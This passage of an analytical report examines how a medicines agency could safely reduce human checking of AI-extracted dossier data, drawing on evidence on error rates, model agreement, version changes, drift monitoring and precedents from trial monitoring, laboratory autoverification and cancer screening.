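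The set-up with the self-check failed to hold the error tolerance, and so did the set-up with citations and confidence, in three of 20 configurations. The abstract is wrong that only the first one failed. A firm that read only the abstract might think it could safely skip half of its checks.

Ahuja also warns that choosing the threshold with hindsight understates the burden by a factor of 2.7. That figure comes from the plain set-up, which had no confidence score to set a threshold on (the burden was 37.5 per cent with hindsight and 100 per cent without). With citations and confidence scores, the factor is only about 1.2. With the self-check, the burden is lower without hindsight than with it, probably because the threshold was too lenient in the configurations that exceeded the tolerance.

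The finding that a plain tool needs 100 per cent review is partly a result of the method, which lets reviewers skip items only on the basis of confidence scores. In the extraction task, every model got every field right in all three set-ups. With a large enough sample of such results for a field, a firm could use the bounds given earlier to accept every extraction of that field unchecked, without confidence scores. The scores matter most for tasks where the tool makes too many errors to accept all its output unchecked, such as reconciling balances.

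The tolerance figures also seem to assume that reviewers catch and correct every error in the output they check. On the reconciliation task, the tool with citations and confidence was 80 per cent accurate. If people reviewed all of its output and caught 80 per cent of the errors, about 4 per cent of the output would still be wrong, which is four times the tolerance.

This preprint is by one independent researcher and covers financial documents. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones, and Ahuja calls the sample modest. A medicines agency shouldn't rely on his percentages, but it could copy his method of setting the threshold on some cases and measuring the burden on others.

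### Agreement between models as a signal

If a tool's confidence scores are uninformative, an agency can run a second model and send people the items on which the two disagree. The main advantage is that this needs no answer key. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that any signal from a single model has built-in limits, and proposes measuring how improbable a model's answer is according to a second model. The agency can also require more than two models to agree. *Beyond human gold standards*, a test of small language models on abstracts of rheumatology trials, found that requiring more models to agree raised accuracy but lowered coverage.

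Requiring models to agree can also be too strict a test. In *From API to Action*, four models extracted data from 67 clinical trials. They agreed less than half the time on which part of the body a treatment targeted, yet experts judged between 94 and 99 per cent of the answers correct on average. Many of the disagreements were only differences in wording, so people checking every disagreement would have reviewed many correct answers.

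Errors that both models make are more dangerous than errors only one makes, because nobody checks the items on which the models agree. Suppose two models each get 5 per cent of 10,000 items wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 25 items. Even if their wrong answers matched on all 25, the agency would accept about 9,050 items with an error rate of 0.3 per cent. If instead half of each model's errors were identical to the other's, the models would agree on 9,500 items, and 250 of those, or 2.6 per cent, would be wrong. Checkers would have fewer items to review, but the record would contain ten times as many unchecked errors.

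Models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3 per cent accurate, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

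Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker test. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed an experiment in which graduate students asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, difficult science questions, repeating each one 50 times. When at least 80 per cent of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. Agreement predicted correctness in every comparison Ding made, but weakly.

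Shared errors are rarer in panels of models from different developers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four such models were unanimously wrong on six of 198 science questions and none of 530 mathematics questions. On inspection, two of the six were not genuine shared errors. In the other four, all the models had relied on the same mistaken convention or rule of thumb.

Most of this evidence comes from exam-style questions, and extraction may be different. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, whereas a model can misread a number in many ways. In the 2024 test of Elicit and ChatGPT, the two tools made an identical error only once in 90 cases. But some mistakes are easy for any reader to make, such as taking a figure from the neighbouring column or confusing a patient's first operation with the second. In *From API to Action*, for example, all four models made the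 same error on a trial that combined non-invasive brain stimulation with implanted electrodes. The paper describes this rare kind of error as the one that most needs human oversight.

An agency can measure how often two models agree on a wrong answer in its own documents by treating agreement like any other confidence score. It checks a random sample of the agreed answers against the source and applies the same bounds. Finding no errors in 299 answers would support a claim that fewer than 1 per cent of agreed answers are wrong, though the sample must be larger if errors cluster. People have to do the checking, because a third model might repeat an error that the first two share.

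## What robustness evidence has to show

If a tool extracts 299 randomly chosen values without an error, its error rate is very probably below 1 per cent for documents like those in the sample. An agency that wants to check less has to infer something more: because the tool was accurate on the test set, it will be accurate on the dossier that arrives next month. That inference needs six conditions to hold:

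- The new documents resemble the test documents.
- The tool is accurate enough in every subgroup that matters.
- It gives the same answers when someone runs it again.
- Small changes in the instructions or the page layout don't change its answers.
- The model is still the version that the agency tested.
- The answer key was right.

### Documents unlike the test documents

An agency can test the first condition by running the tool on a recent sample of its own dossiers. Outsiders can't do this because the dossiers are confidential, but trial protocols are a fairly close substitute. A protocol sets out how a company will run a trial, and drug reviewers read protocols too. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, Lin, Low and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 150 public protocols with a median length of 122 pages. The best F1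 score was 87.8 per cent for the criteria that decide who may join a trial, and 67.4 per cent for the trial's endpoints, the outcomes it measures. When a model also had to match each endpoint to the right objective, the best score was 58.7 per cent.

Some of the lost marks were for harmless differences, because an answer had to match the key exactly apart from formatting. But other differences changed a criterion's meaning. Lin and colleagues found 308 altered numbers and 167 altered comparison signs in criteria that the models had otherwise copied almost word for word. In one, "at least 100 metres" became "more than 100 metres". The nine models had nearly 36,000 criteria to copy between them, so these changes affected a little over 1 per cent, which is far too many for a field like dose. The models had usually opened the right pages and made their errors while copying.

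Scanned pages cause further errors. Sixteen of the 150 protocols had no text that a program could read directly, so a model had to look at an image of the page or use optical character recognition (OCR), which converts an image into text. GPT-6 Astra always did one or the other when necessary, but Opus 5 did so in only 68 per cent of such cases when extracting objectives and endpoints.

*From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) measured how OCR errors affect extraction. Five small models received the same forms and receipts as clean text and as the output of three OCR programs. The best model on clean forms got 50 per cent of fields exactly right, but only 25 per cent with text from one OCR program and 6 per cent with text from another. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the model that did best on clean text was no longer the best, so an agency that chose its tool using clean text might choose the wrong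 one.

One receipt was dated 7/6/2016. The OCR program turned this into "7/0z018", and the model returned 7/02/2018. A person can see that "7/0z018" isn't a date, but 7/02/2018 looks like any other date. These models were small and didn't receive the page images, so larger current models probably do better. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger but now old model, did receive images. According to *Robustness of Structured Data Extraction from Perspectively Distorted Documents* (2025), skewed pages particularly harmed its ability to recognise a document's structure.

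There is less evidence on other languages. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) included Japanese and English papers but didn't report results separately for each language. An agency that receives safety reports in several languages would have to test each language.

### Subgroups and the packaging site

A tool can pass on average and fail badly on a small subgroup, as GPT-4.1 did on the sections of drug labels about children. A random sample may not reveal this. If such a section supplies 2 per cent of all extractions, a sample of 299 will contain about six from it. Even if all six are right, the section's true error rate could be as high as 39 per cent. The agency therefore needs a separate sample and passing score for each subgroup it cares about.

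*Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a tool for the UK Health Security Agency. The tool's answers were acceptable for 56 per cent of fields from randomised trials and 86 per cent from cross-sectional studies. But the test included only two trials and three cross-sectional studies, too few to establish whether the tool does worse on trials.

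The most vivid account of a subgroup failure is Sachin Bhandari's anecdote in Pharmaceutical Online. In it, a tool trained at a sterile-products factory never rated a packaging site's deviations as high-risk. A careful reviewer might have disputed one of its ratings but would have had no reason to suspect the tool itself, since medium is a reasonable rating for many deviations.

If 10 per cent of deviations at comparable sites are high-risk, a tool that rated this site properly would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of rating none of 60 deviations high. A reviewer could learn almost nothing from a single medium rating, so someone had to compare the ratings to notice the problem. The client then tightened its rules to require a formal change and an assessment before staff use the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

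### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Simmons and colleagues measured this by having Llama 3-70B extract 116 fields from 16 public-health studies ten times each, with identical instructions. For each field, they counted the largest group of identical answers, which averaged 7.1 out of ten. The average was 9.4 for the study's design and 5.5 for its outcomes.

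Some of the differences were only in wording, and the reviewers considered the results acceptable in 69 per cent of cases. Consistent answers could still be wrong. For each of two trials, the tool gave the same description of the control group all ten times, but the reviewers found a minor error in one description and a major error in the other.

In 2024, Oami and colleagues ran three models on 36 sepsis studies in three sessions. They separated background data, such as a study's design and patients, from outcome data, such as deaths.

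| Model | Background correct | Background consistent | Outcomes correct | Outcomes consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 76.3% | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% | 56.9% |

Outcome data were less accurate and less consistent. Gemini's were consistent about twice as often as they were correct, so Gemini must often have repeated the same mistake, usually an omission. The researchers used the vendors' websites and didn't control the model versions, so updates between sessions may explain some of the inconsistency.

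These models are old, but newer ones also vary. *Accelerating metadata annotation in collaborative research centers* compared five runs of six current models that labelled biomedical data. On average, two runs of the same model shared between 78 and 91 per cent of the labels that either run produced. Fixing the version, the instructions and the random settings reduces the variation but doesn't remove it, because the vendor still controls how its computers process each request. The variation also depends on the type of field. In *OpenRad*, repeated extractions of titles, authors and links were stable, while descriptions of a model's limitations varied, mostly in wording.

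A model's judgements can vary more between runs than its extractions of simple facts. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* reports that GPT-5-mini gave the same rating in all five runs for 62 per cent of 1,019 judgements about study quality. Taking the majority rating across the five runs barely improved its performance.

An error rate from a single run can still be useful when results vary between runs, because in a large test, errors that appear in one run and not the next should roughly balance out. But the errors will fall on different items each time. If a reviewer corrects a tool's output and a colleague later runs the tool again, the new record may contain errors that nobody has checked, so the agency should keep the corrected record instead of regenerating it.

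### Wording and layout

An agency can test whether wording matters by writing several instructions that its staff consider equivalent and comparing the results. Oami and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" changed accuracy on background data by less than two percentage points. But when they asked Gemini to look for problems in its answer and improve it, its accuracy on outcomes rose from 28 to 63 per cent. Both figures have wide confidence intervals, but an agency that tested only one of the two instructions could have reached a very different view of the model.

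The choice of worked examples in an instruction also affects accuracy. Anvari gave one model three examples before each form and varied only which three were used. Even among sets of similar complexity, the model's score for partly or fully correct values ranged from 0.54 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Instructions can also cause errors directly. Simmons and colleagues instructed their tool to describe any relevant subgroups of participants, and it sometimes reported subgroups for studies that described none.

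If the agency runs each wording only once, it can mistake chance for an effect of the wording. *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling*, a paper on combining cause-and-effect diagrams, reports that randomness accounted for up to 96 per cent of the variation in results. The agency should run each wording several times and check whether results differ more between wordings than between runs of the same wording.

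Layout matters most in tables. Lin and colleagues asked the models to copy the schedules that show which tests patients have at each visit. In most failed runs, the model had misread the table's structure, typically putting marks in the wrong cells. One misread merged cell can shift every later mark on the page. An agency could test for this by splitting merged cells or moving a footnote in a table whose contents it knows, then checking whether the answers change.

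### New model versions

A new version of a model may be better on average and still get some items wrong that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied this in small open models, using exam questions, mathematics and programming. In the five updates they focused on, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on one programming benchmark, the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old versions had solved.

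No single warning sign, such as low confidence, identified the newly wrong answers across all tasks and updates. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old version. This clearly helped in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old version also got wrong some questions that the new one had answered correctly.

Instructions that suit one version of a model may not suit the next. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that rate how relevant documents are to a search. With one set of instructions, 6.7 per cent of the ratings that Llama 3 got right were wrong after the move to Llama 3.1. With another set, the share of correct ratings that became wrong was much higher in nearly every family of models. An agency therefore has to test the new version with its own instructions.

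None of these tasks was extraction, but Lin and colleagues' results include a similar case. Claude Opus 5 scored 86.0 per cent on schedule tables, against 54.7 per cent for Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. But Opus 5 did worse at listing a trial's phases in order, with 38.6 per cent against 61.1. That comparison covers only three protocols, and the scoring was harsh, because one extra phase puts every later phase out of position.

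### The answer key

Errors in the answer key can make a good tool look worse than it is, which limits what an agency can show. If 1 per cent of the key's values are wrong, the agency can't show that a tool has an error rate below 0.5 per cent.

Lin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 draft most of their answer key. An expert then checked every field against the protocol, and a lead annotator reviewed the result. This saves time, but verifying a draft risks anchoring the experts to its answers. Any errors they missed would favour models that make the same mistakes as Sonnet, which may include other Claude models.

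Even with a good answer key, people have to decide whether an answer matches it. In the study by Oami and colleagues, two reviewers agreed in only 76 per cent of cases on whether ChatGPT-4o's outcome data contained an error, and a third person settled the rest. For doses and deaths, an agency would do better to build the key by independent double extraction and write down in advance what counts as a match.

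### Applicants who know that a tool reads first

Companies may write their dossiers differently once they know that a tool reads them first. Some changes would help extraction, such as simpler tables, text in place of scanned images, and a single, clearly labelled place for each result. Others could make extraction less reliable without anyone stating a falsehood. For example, a company could repeat favourable results wherever a tool is likely to search and put unfavourable ones in places that tools often miss.

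Companies already try to present their products well to human reviewers, and they would have the same incentive with an AI tool. This weakens the case for relying on old tests, because dossiers written before the tool existed can't show how companies will write for it. An agency can respond by testing the tool on recent submissions and having someone read a few randomly chosen dossiers in full. It could also avoid announcing which fields go unchecked, though it would then be less open about its methods.

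### After an agency reduces its checks

When people stop checking a field, the agency no longer gets the corrections that would reveal new errors, so it should keep checking a sample of that field's extractions. The sample has to be random, because people would tend to pick items that already look odd if they chose it themselves.

Between samples, the agency can watch for *drift*, a gradual change in the documents or in the tool's output. Without an answer key, it can still track the share of fields the tool leaves blank, the share it marks as low-confidence, the share of pages that are scans, and the pattern of answers for each company or site. If a tool usually leaves 3 per cent of dose fields blank and this month leaves 9 per cent, someone should find out why. The packaging site would have stood out on a chart of ratings by site. But accuracy can fall while these figures stay steady, since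 a tool could misread more doses without leaving more of them blank.

Some events should prompt a new test straight away, whatever the figures show. They include a new model version, new instructions, a different OCR program and a type of document that the agency hasn't tested.

The agency also needs to decide in advance what result will bring back full checking. Otherwise, staff who have come to depend on the time saved may find reasons to dismiss a bad month. Suppose the agency accepts 6,000 extractions a month without routine checking, and estimates from tests that 0.5 per cent contain errors. Each month, staff check a random sample of 400 and expect to find about two errors. If they find six or more, the agency resumes full checking.

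| True error rate | Errors expected in 400 | Chance of finding six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 4 | 21% |
| 2% | 8 | 81% |
| 3% | 12 | 98% |

If the error rate has not changed, this trigger will cause a false alarm about once in five years. If the rate rises to 2 per cent, the agency has an 81 per cent chance of noticing within a month and a 96 per cent chance within two. The trigger is poor at detecting a rise to 1 per cent. If a rise that small would matter, the agency needs a larger sample or a second trigger that adds up errors over several months.

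The table assumes the checkers find every error in the sample. If they find only 80 per cent, the chance of noticing a 2 per cent error rate in the first month falls from 81 to about 62 per cent. Errors can also cluster, so six errors from one badly scanned dossier may mean the dossier is unusual rather than that the tool has deteriorated. The agency should still return to full checking while it investigates.

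When the trigger is met, the agency should also have people check every extraction accepted since the last satisfactory sample, starting with the fields where an error could do most harm. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the 6,000 extractions accepted in a month would contain about 120 errors instead of the expected 30. This protection requires a monthly sample of 400 checks, a small fraction of the 6,000 saved.

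### Models that vendors control

Critics can object that this evidence won't last. Vendors release new models every few months and, as Drapeau warns, may change an existing one without telling customers. The FDA has already moved Elsa from Claude to Gemini, and an error rate measured on one would be weak evidence about the other. If every change makes the old results obsolete, an agency could spend more time on testing than it saves on checking.

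One way to make results repeatable is to run an open model on one's own computers, lock its version, and log the instructions and settings for every run, as *A review for navigating the trade-offs* recommends. It warns that the controls some vendors offer for repeatability have not worked reliably. In a small test described in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, two open models with fixed random settings gave identical results in three runs, while results from the vendor-run Gemini 2.0 Flash varied slightly. The models were choosing studies for a review, not extracting data.

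A model that an agency can run itself may be less accurate. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 32.5 per cent on schedule tables, compared with 83.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The open model reached 75.1 per cent when it was given detailed task guidance and checked its own output. An agency might accept the remaining gap in exchange for a model that doesn't change, but it would have to check more of the output.

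The other answer is to make retesting quick. An agency that has built a good answer key can run each new version on the same documents and use a program to pick out the answers that have changed. This is cheap, since running GPT-6 Astra on all 134 protocols in Lin and colleagues' eligibility test would cost about $180 at the average they report.

When comparing a new version with the old one, the agency should look at which answers changed as well as the total number of errors. Suppose the new version corrects 40 of the old version's errors in 5,000 test items and introduces 15 new ones. It makes 25 fewer errors overall, but if 12 of the 15 new errors are in doses, the agency should go back to checking doses. It can leave the other fields unchecked if they still meet their own criteria.

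The agency can't run a quick retest after a change it doesn't know about. It can reduce the risk from silent changes by running part of the test set every week, and by requiring the vendor to announce changes and keep old versions available for a stated period. A test set also becomes less informative with use. If staff adjust the instructions after each failure until the tool passes, they will eventually fit them to those particular documents. The agency should add new dossiers every year and reserve some that nobody uses to adjust the instructions.

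## Where medicine has stopped checking every result

Medicine has already given up full human checks in several areas. Drug companies used to compare most of the data from a clinical trial with the patients' records. Laboratory staff used to look at each test result before releasing it. A trained person used to read every cervical smear, and two radiologists used to read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening. The evidence for reducing these checks ranged from regulators' experience to a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

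### Clinical trials

When a patient in a trial has a blood test, hospital staff copy the result from her medical record into a form for the company running the trial. In *source data verification*, a monitor working for the company visits the hospital and compares the form with the record. This is much like checking an AI extraction, except that a person did the copying.

In major trials, monitors typically visited each hospital every four to eight weeks, according to FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013). Companies sent them this often partly because they believed FDA wanted them to verify all the data. But US regulations required "proper monitoring" without specifying a method, and regulators had already relied on large heart-attack trials that had no regular site visits.

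The guidance encouraged companies to decide in advance which data and procedures were critical and concentrate on those. Critical items include patients' consent, their eligibility, the trial's main outcomes and serious side effects. For something like body weight, a company might check little or nothing unless the data looked odd. The FDA reasoned that a few random errors in patients' ages would rarely change a trial's result, whereas a few errors in the main outcome, or a failure to report a rare side effect, could change it completely. It also encouraged *centralised monitoring*, in which staff analyse the incoming data remotely. If one hospital's blood-pressure readings vary far less than everyone else's, someone may have made them up.

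The agency acknowledged that there was little evidence on how well any monitoring method worked, including site visits. It cited a review of one international trial, which found that centralised monitoring could have identified more than 90 per cent of the problems that monitors found on site. Otherwise it relied largely on its experience of inspections and applications.

In 2014, Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues published more detailed figures in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, which analysed 1,168 trials for TransCelerate, a non-profit set up by drug companies. Hospital staff had later corrected 3.7 per cent of the data they entered. Source data verification led to corrections in a median of 1.1 per cent of the data, so monitors checked about 90 items for each one corrected. Site visits devoted mainly to this work could take up to a quarter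 of a trial's budget.

Sheetz and colleagues concluded that source data verification has a negligible effect on data quality. Their figures don't fully support this, because the researchers couldn't separate critical data from the rest. If 1.1 per cent of doses were wrong, the cost rule described earlier would probably require checking every dose. The rate varied by type of study, from 0.5 per cent in studies of how the body processes a drug to 2.7 per cent in cancer trials.

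They also examined 1,376 major or critical problems that auditors had found at eight companies. Only 11 per cent concerned source data verification. Another 39 per cent concerned the broader review of whether a hospital kept adequate records and its staff followed the trial's rules. But companies still verified most of their data at the time, so auditors may have found few copying errors because monitors had already corrected them. The researchers worked for drug companies, which pay for the checks, and for Medidata, which sells trial technology.

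Sheetz and colleagues cite better evidence from a cancer trial, in which other researchers compared fully verified data with unverified data. The errors were mostly random and did not affect the trial's main conclusions, although they did affect one secondary analysis. Even full verification missed four ineligible patients.

The strongest argument for keeping some site visits is that they may uncover side effects that would otherwise go unrecorded. A company can easily notice a missing blood-pressure reading remotely because it expects one from every scheduled appointment, but it doesn't know how many side effects to expect. In the median trial, hospital staff entered 7.5 per cent of side effects within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8 per cent within a week. For serious side effects, the figures were 1.7 and 3.6 per cent. Monitors probably prompted many of these entries, though some may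 simply have been late.

Risk-based monitoring has since become the international norm. ICH E6, the international guideline on good clinical practice, allowed companies to vary their monitoring in 1996. Its third revision, E6(R3), adopted in January 2025, calls for oversight in proportion to risk. However, *Evaluating the evaluators*, a later study of monitoring methods, noted that nobody had tested how well such methods find the critical errors that affect a trial's integrity.

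### Laboratory results

Hospital laboratories went further and let computers release many results that no staff member has seen. In *autoverification*, a program applies fixed rules to each result. For a potassium level, it may check that the value is within set limits and has not changed implausibly since the patient's last test, that the blood sample was not damaged, and that the analyser passed its latest quality control. The program can send a result to the doctor if it passes every rule, and a technologist looks at any result that fails one.

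Laboratories test the rules before relying on them. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* describes how one hospital followed AUTO10-A, a standard from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). The hospital first ran the rules on old records, including abnormal cases that the program should stop. It then ran them on live results on separate computers, while a technologist and a specialist still verified every case. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* also require a laboratory to set its criteria before testing and to stop autoverification if any criterion is not met.

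*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that under China's standard, a laboratory should test its autoverification rules for at least three months, on at least 50,000 reports, or both. Every year it should recheck them for at least ten working days, on at least 5,000 reports, or both.

Jin and colleagues work for a company whose program releases about 80,000 reports a day. For each type of test, staff first review a set number of reports, such as 3,000, that the program has passed. If they change one because a rule was wrong or missing, the count goes back to zero and automatic release stops. By the calculation given earlier, 3,000 reports in a row without an error would support a claim that fewer than 0.1 per cent are wrong. But the staff can see that the program has marked these reports green, which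 may make them less likely to look for errors.

The company has released more than 3.5 million reports this way since 2019 without a clinical complaint. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a doctor who receives a plausible but wrong result has no reason to complain.

Published release rates vary widely and depend on what the laboratory counts. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* reports that a program verified 71.1 per cent of tests but only 21 per cent of tubes. A tube often supplies several tests, and a person has to look at the tube if any of them fails. If a tube has five tests and each independently has a 71.1 per cent chance of passing, all five will pass about 18 per cent of the time. Similarly, a regulator could accept 90 per cent of a tool's extractions unchecked and still have to open almost every dossier.

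Error rates among the released results are harder to find. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, two senior technologists checked 151 of the 4,540 results that passed during a trial run and found no errors. The laboratory then released 43,224 of 57,488 specimens automatically over three months in 2022. Finding no errors in 151 results rules out only error rates above about 2 per cent, or some 850 of the released specimens. The true number was probably much lower, but the sample was too small to show this.

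### Cervical smears

The closest precedent for leaving some of a tool's output unchecked is AutoPap, a machine that examined cervical smears for abnormal cells. The FDA first approved it in September 1995 for rescreening slides that people had already read, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1995). NeoPath, the manufacturer, also wanted it to be used to select slides that nobody needed to read.

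The FDA's expert panel rejected that use in September 1996, as The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reports. NeoPath returned with results from about 31,500 slides, and in January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories, in which AutoPap missed fewer abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms than existing practice.

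*Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998) records the safeguards in the May 1998 approval. AutoPap could set aside up to 25 per cent of the slides it processed successfully as needing no further review. It had to select at least 15 per cent for a second human reading, and laboratories could not use it on slides they considered high-risk. With 10,000 slides, people would leave up to 2,500 unread and read at least 1,500 twice. If AutoPap set aside the full 25 per cent, second readings would take up most of the time saved, and the total number of readings would fall from 10,000 to about 9,000.

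A British trial, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), later measured what an updated version of the machine, FocalPoint, would miss. Staff read 48,271 slides twice, once unaided and once with one of two automated systems. They also read the slides that FocalPoint would have set aside, to find the abnormalities nobody would have seen. The researchers counted cases of CIN2+, meaning cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat.

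FocalPoint set aside 22 per cent of slides, and these accounted for 3.1 per cent of the CIN2+ cases that the trial detected. Slides chosen at random would have accounted for about 22 per cent. Among routine screening samples alone, FocalPoint would have missed under 1 per cent of cases. These figures exclude any disease that both readings missed.

People who read slides with the machines' help got through 60 to 80 per cent more a day than people working alone, but found 8 per cent fewer cases of CIN2+. Both systems showed readers the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, and readers examined the whole slide only if they saw something suspicious. In most of the missed cases, the system had shown the reader the abnormality, but the reader had failed to recognise it. Staff also found the work more monotonous.

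Kitchener and colleagues therefore recommended against machine-assisted reading, but thought that leaving slides unread was worth considering further. Some human involvement may not always be safer than none. An agency whose checkers see only the passages a tool has selected may work faster but find fewer errors than one whose checkers read the whole document.

In an earlier study cited in the full MAVARIC report, people reviewed 24,503 slides that AutoPap had set aside and found 31 abnormal enough to need follow-up. The study estimated that 99.99 per cent of the slides set aside were free of disease, but only about half of the women who should have had a repeat smear had one.

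England's programme has since switched to testing samples for human papillomavirus first and examining the cells only if the test is positive. Abnormal cells are more common in positive samples, so MAVARIC's result for routine samples may no longer apply. Evidence that a machine is robust can therefore become outdated even when the machine stays the same.

### The MASAI trial

In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers tested using an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, as Lund University explains. The AI system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

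In the first results, AI support reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent and increased the number of cancers detected by 29 per cent, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If each mammogram had one reading or two, a 44 per cent reduction means about 88 per cent had only one.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many the radiologists missed, so the researchers also counted *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. The table combines them with the earlier results. The figures marked "about" are calculations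 from the published rates.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the trial | about 53,000 | about 53,000 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Sensitivity | about 80% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of these cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the sensitivity and specificity for two radiologists come from epocrates.

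The researchers set out to test whether AI-supported reading was *non-inferior*, meaning no worse than the usual method by more than a margin set in advance, and it was. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and credits AI with reducing later diagnoses by 12 per cent. That drop, from 1.76 to 1.55, amounts to about 11 women out of 106,000 and could easily be due to chance.

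Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Earlier treatment may have helped some of the women, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Two years of follow-up can't show how many were in each group.

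MASAI is good evidence that AI can replace the second reader for most mammograms. It is also the only randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show what would happen without the first reader. It also doesn't show that radiologists can ignore wrong advice from the AI, since automation bias could have made them miss some cancers even though they did better overall.

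### Screening with no human reader

The MASAI researchers wrote that AI-supported screening "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice", but they have not claimed that AI could read mammograms alone. In a news release quoted by AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers said the results might justify using AI to reduce radiologists' workload and free them for other clinical tasks.

Some researchers would go further in cervical screening. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a 2020 study of 700,000 women, found that cytologists (specialists who examine cells) agreed with more than 99 per cent of the AI's normal results, and suggested that AI could rule out most women with normal samples. But this agreement doesn't prove that the women were free of disease, since people and AI can overlook the same abnormal cells.

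Newer plans tend to keep people involved. The British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology* describes a model of England's programme in which AI is projected to cut the staff time for reviewing and reporting slides by almost 70 per cent, while experts still make the final diagnosis. In the United States, an FDA review of Genius, a newer digital system, describes specialists examining the images the system presents. However, the FDA allowed a machine to set slides aside with no human reading in 1998, so it has accepted unchecked results for at least one narrow use.

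A trial of breast screening without a human reader could randomly assign the lowest-risk mammograms to one radiologist or none, then count interval cancers. It would have to be very large, because MASAI recorded only about 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women, and they would be rarer still among women with the lowest risk scores.

### How regulatory review compares

Reducing these checks was safer when people could learn later what they had missed, they knew how well the old process worked, the machine received similar material each time, and a person could easily take over in doubtful cases. None of the four examples fully met all four conditions.

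| Setting | Later outcome that reveals misses | Measured human baseline | Stable input | Cheap fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Partly, through audits and data analysis | Partly, through correction rates | Mostly, because the forms are fixed | Fairly, a monitor can visit |
| Laboratories | Partly, if a result doesn't fit the patient | Partly, through agreement with staff | Yes, from calibrated analysers | Yes, staff can hold the result and repeat the test |
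| Cervical screening | Yes, through biopsies and later smears | Yes, a person read the same slides | Mostly, until the programme changed | Yes, a person can read the slide |
| Breast screening | Yes, interval cancers | Yes, two radiologists | Mostly, standard images | Yes, a second radiologist |
| Regulatory review | Rarely | Not for dossiers | Partly | Yes for recorded facts, no for omissions |

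Regulatory review is least able to rely on later outcomes to reveal errors. If a reviewer's record lacks one death from liver failure and the agency approves the drug, more patients may die, but nobody is likely to trace their deaths to the missing entry. A company would probably complain about an extraction error that harmed its application, but it would have less reason to point out one that helped.

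There are exceptions. If the agency has the trial's patient-level data, a statistician may recount the deaths within weeks and discover the error. For other facts, the agency can check its extractions later by having people extract a random sample again from the original documents. Laboratories similarly recheck a sample of released results.

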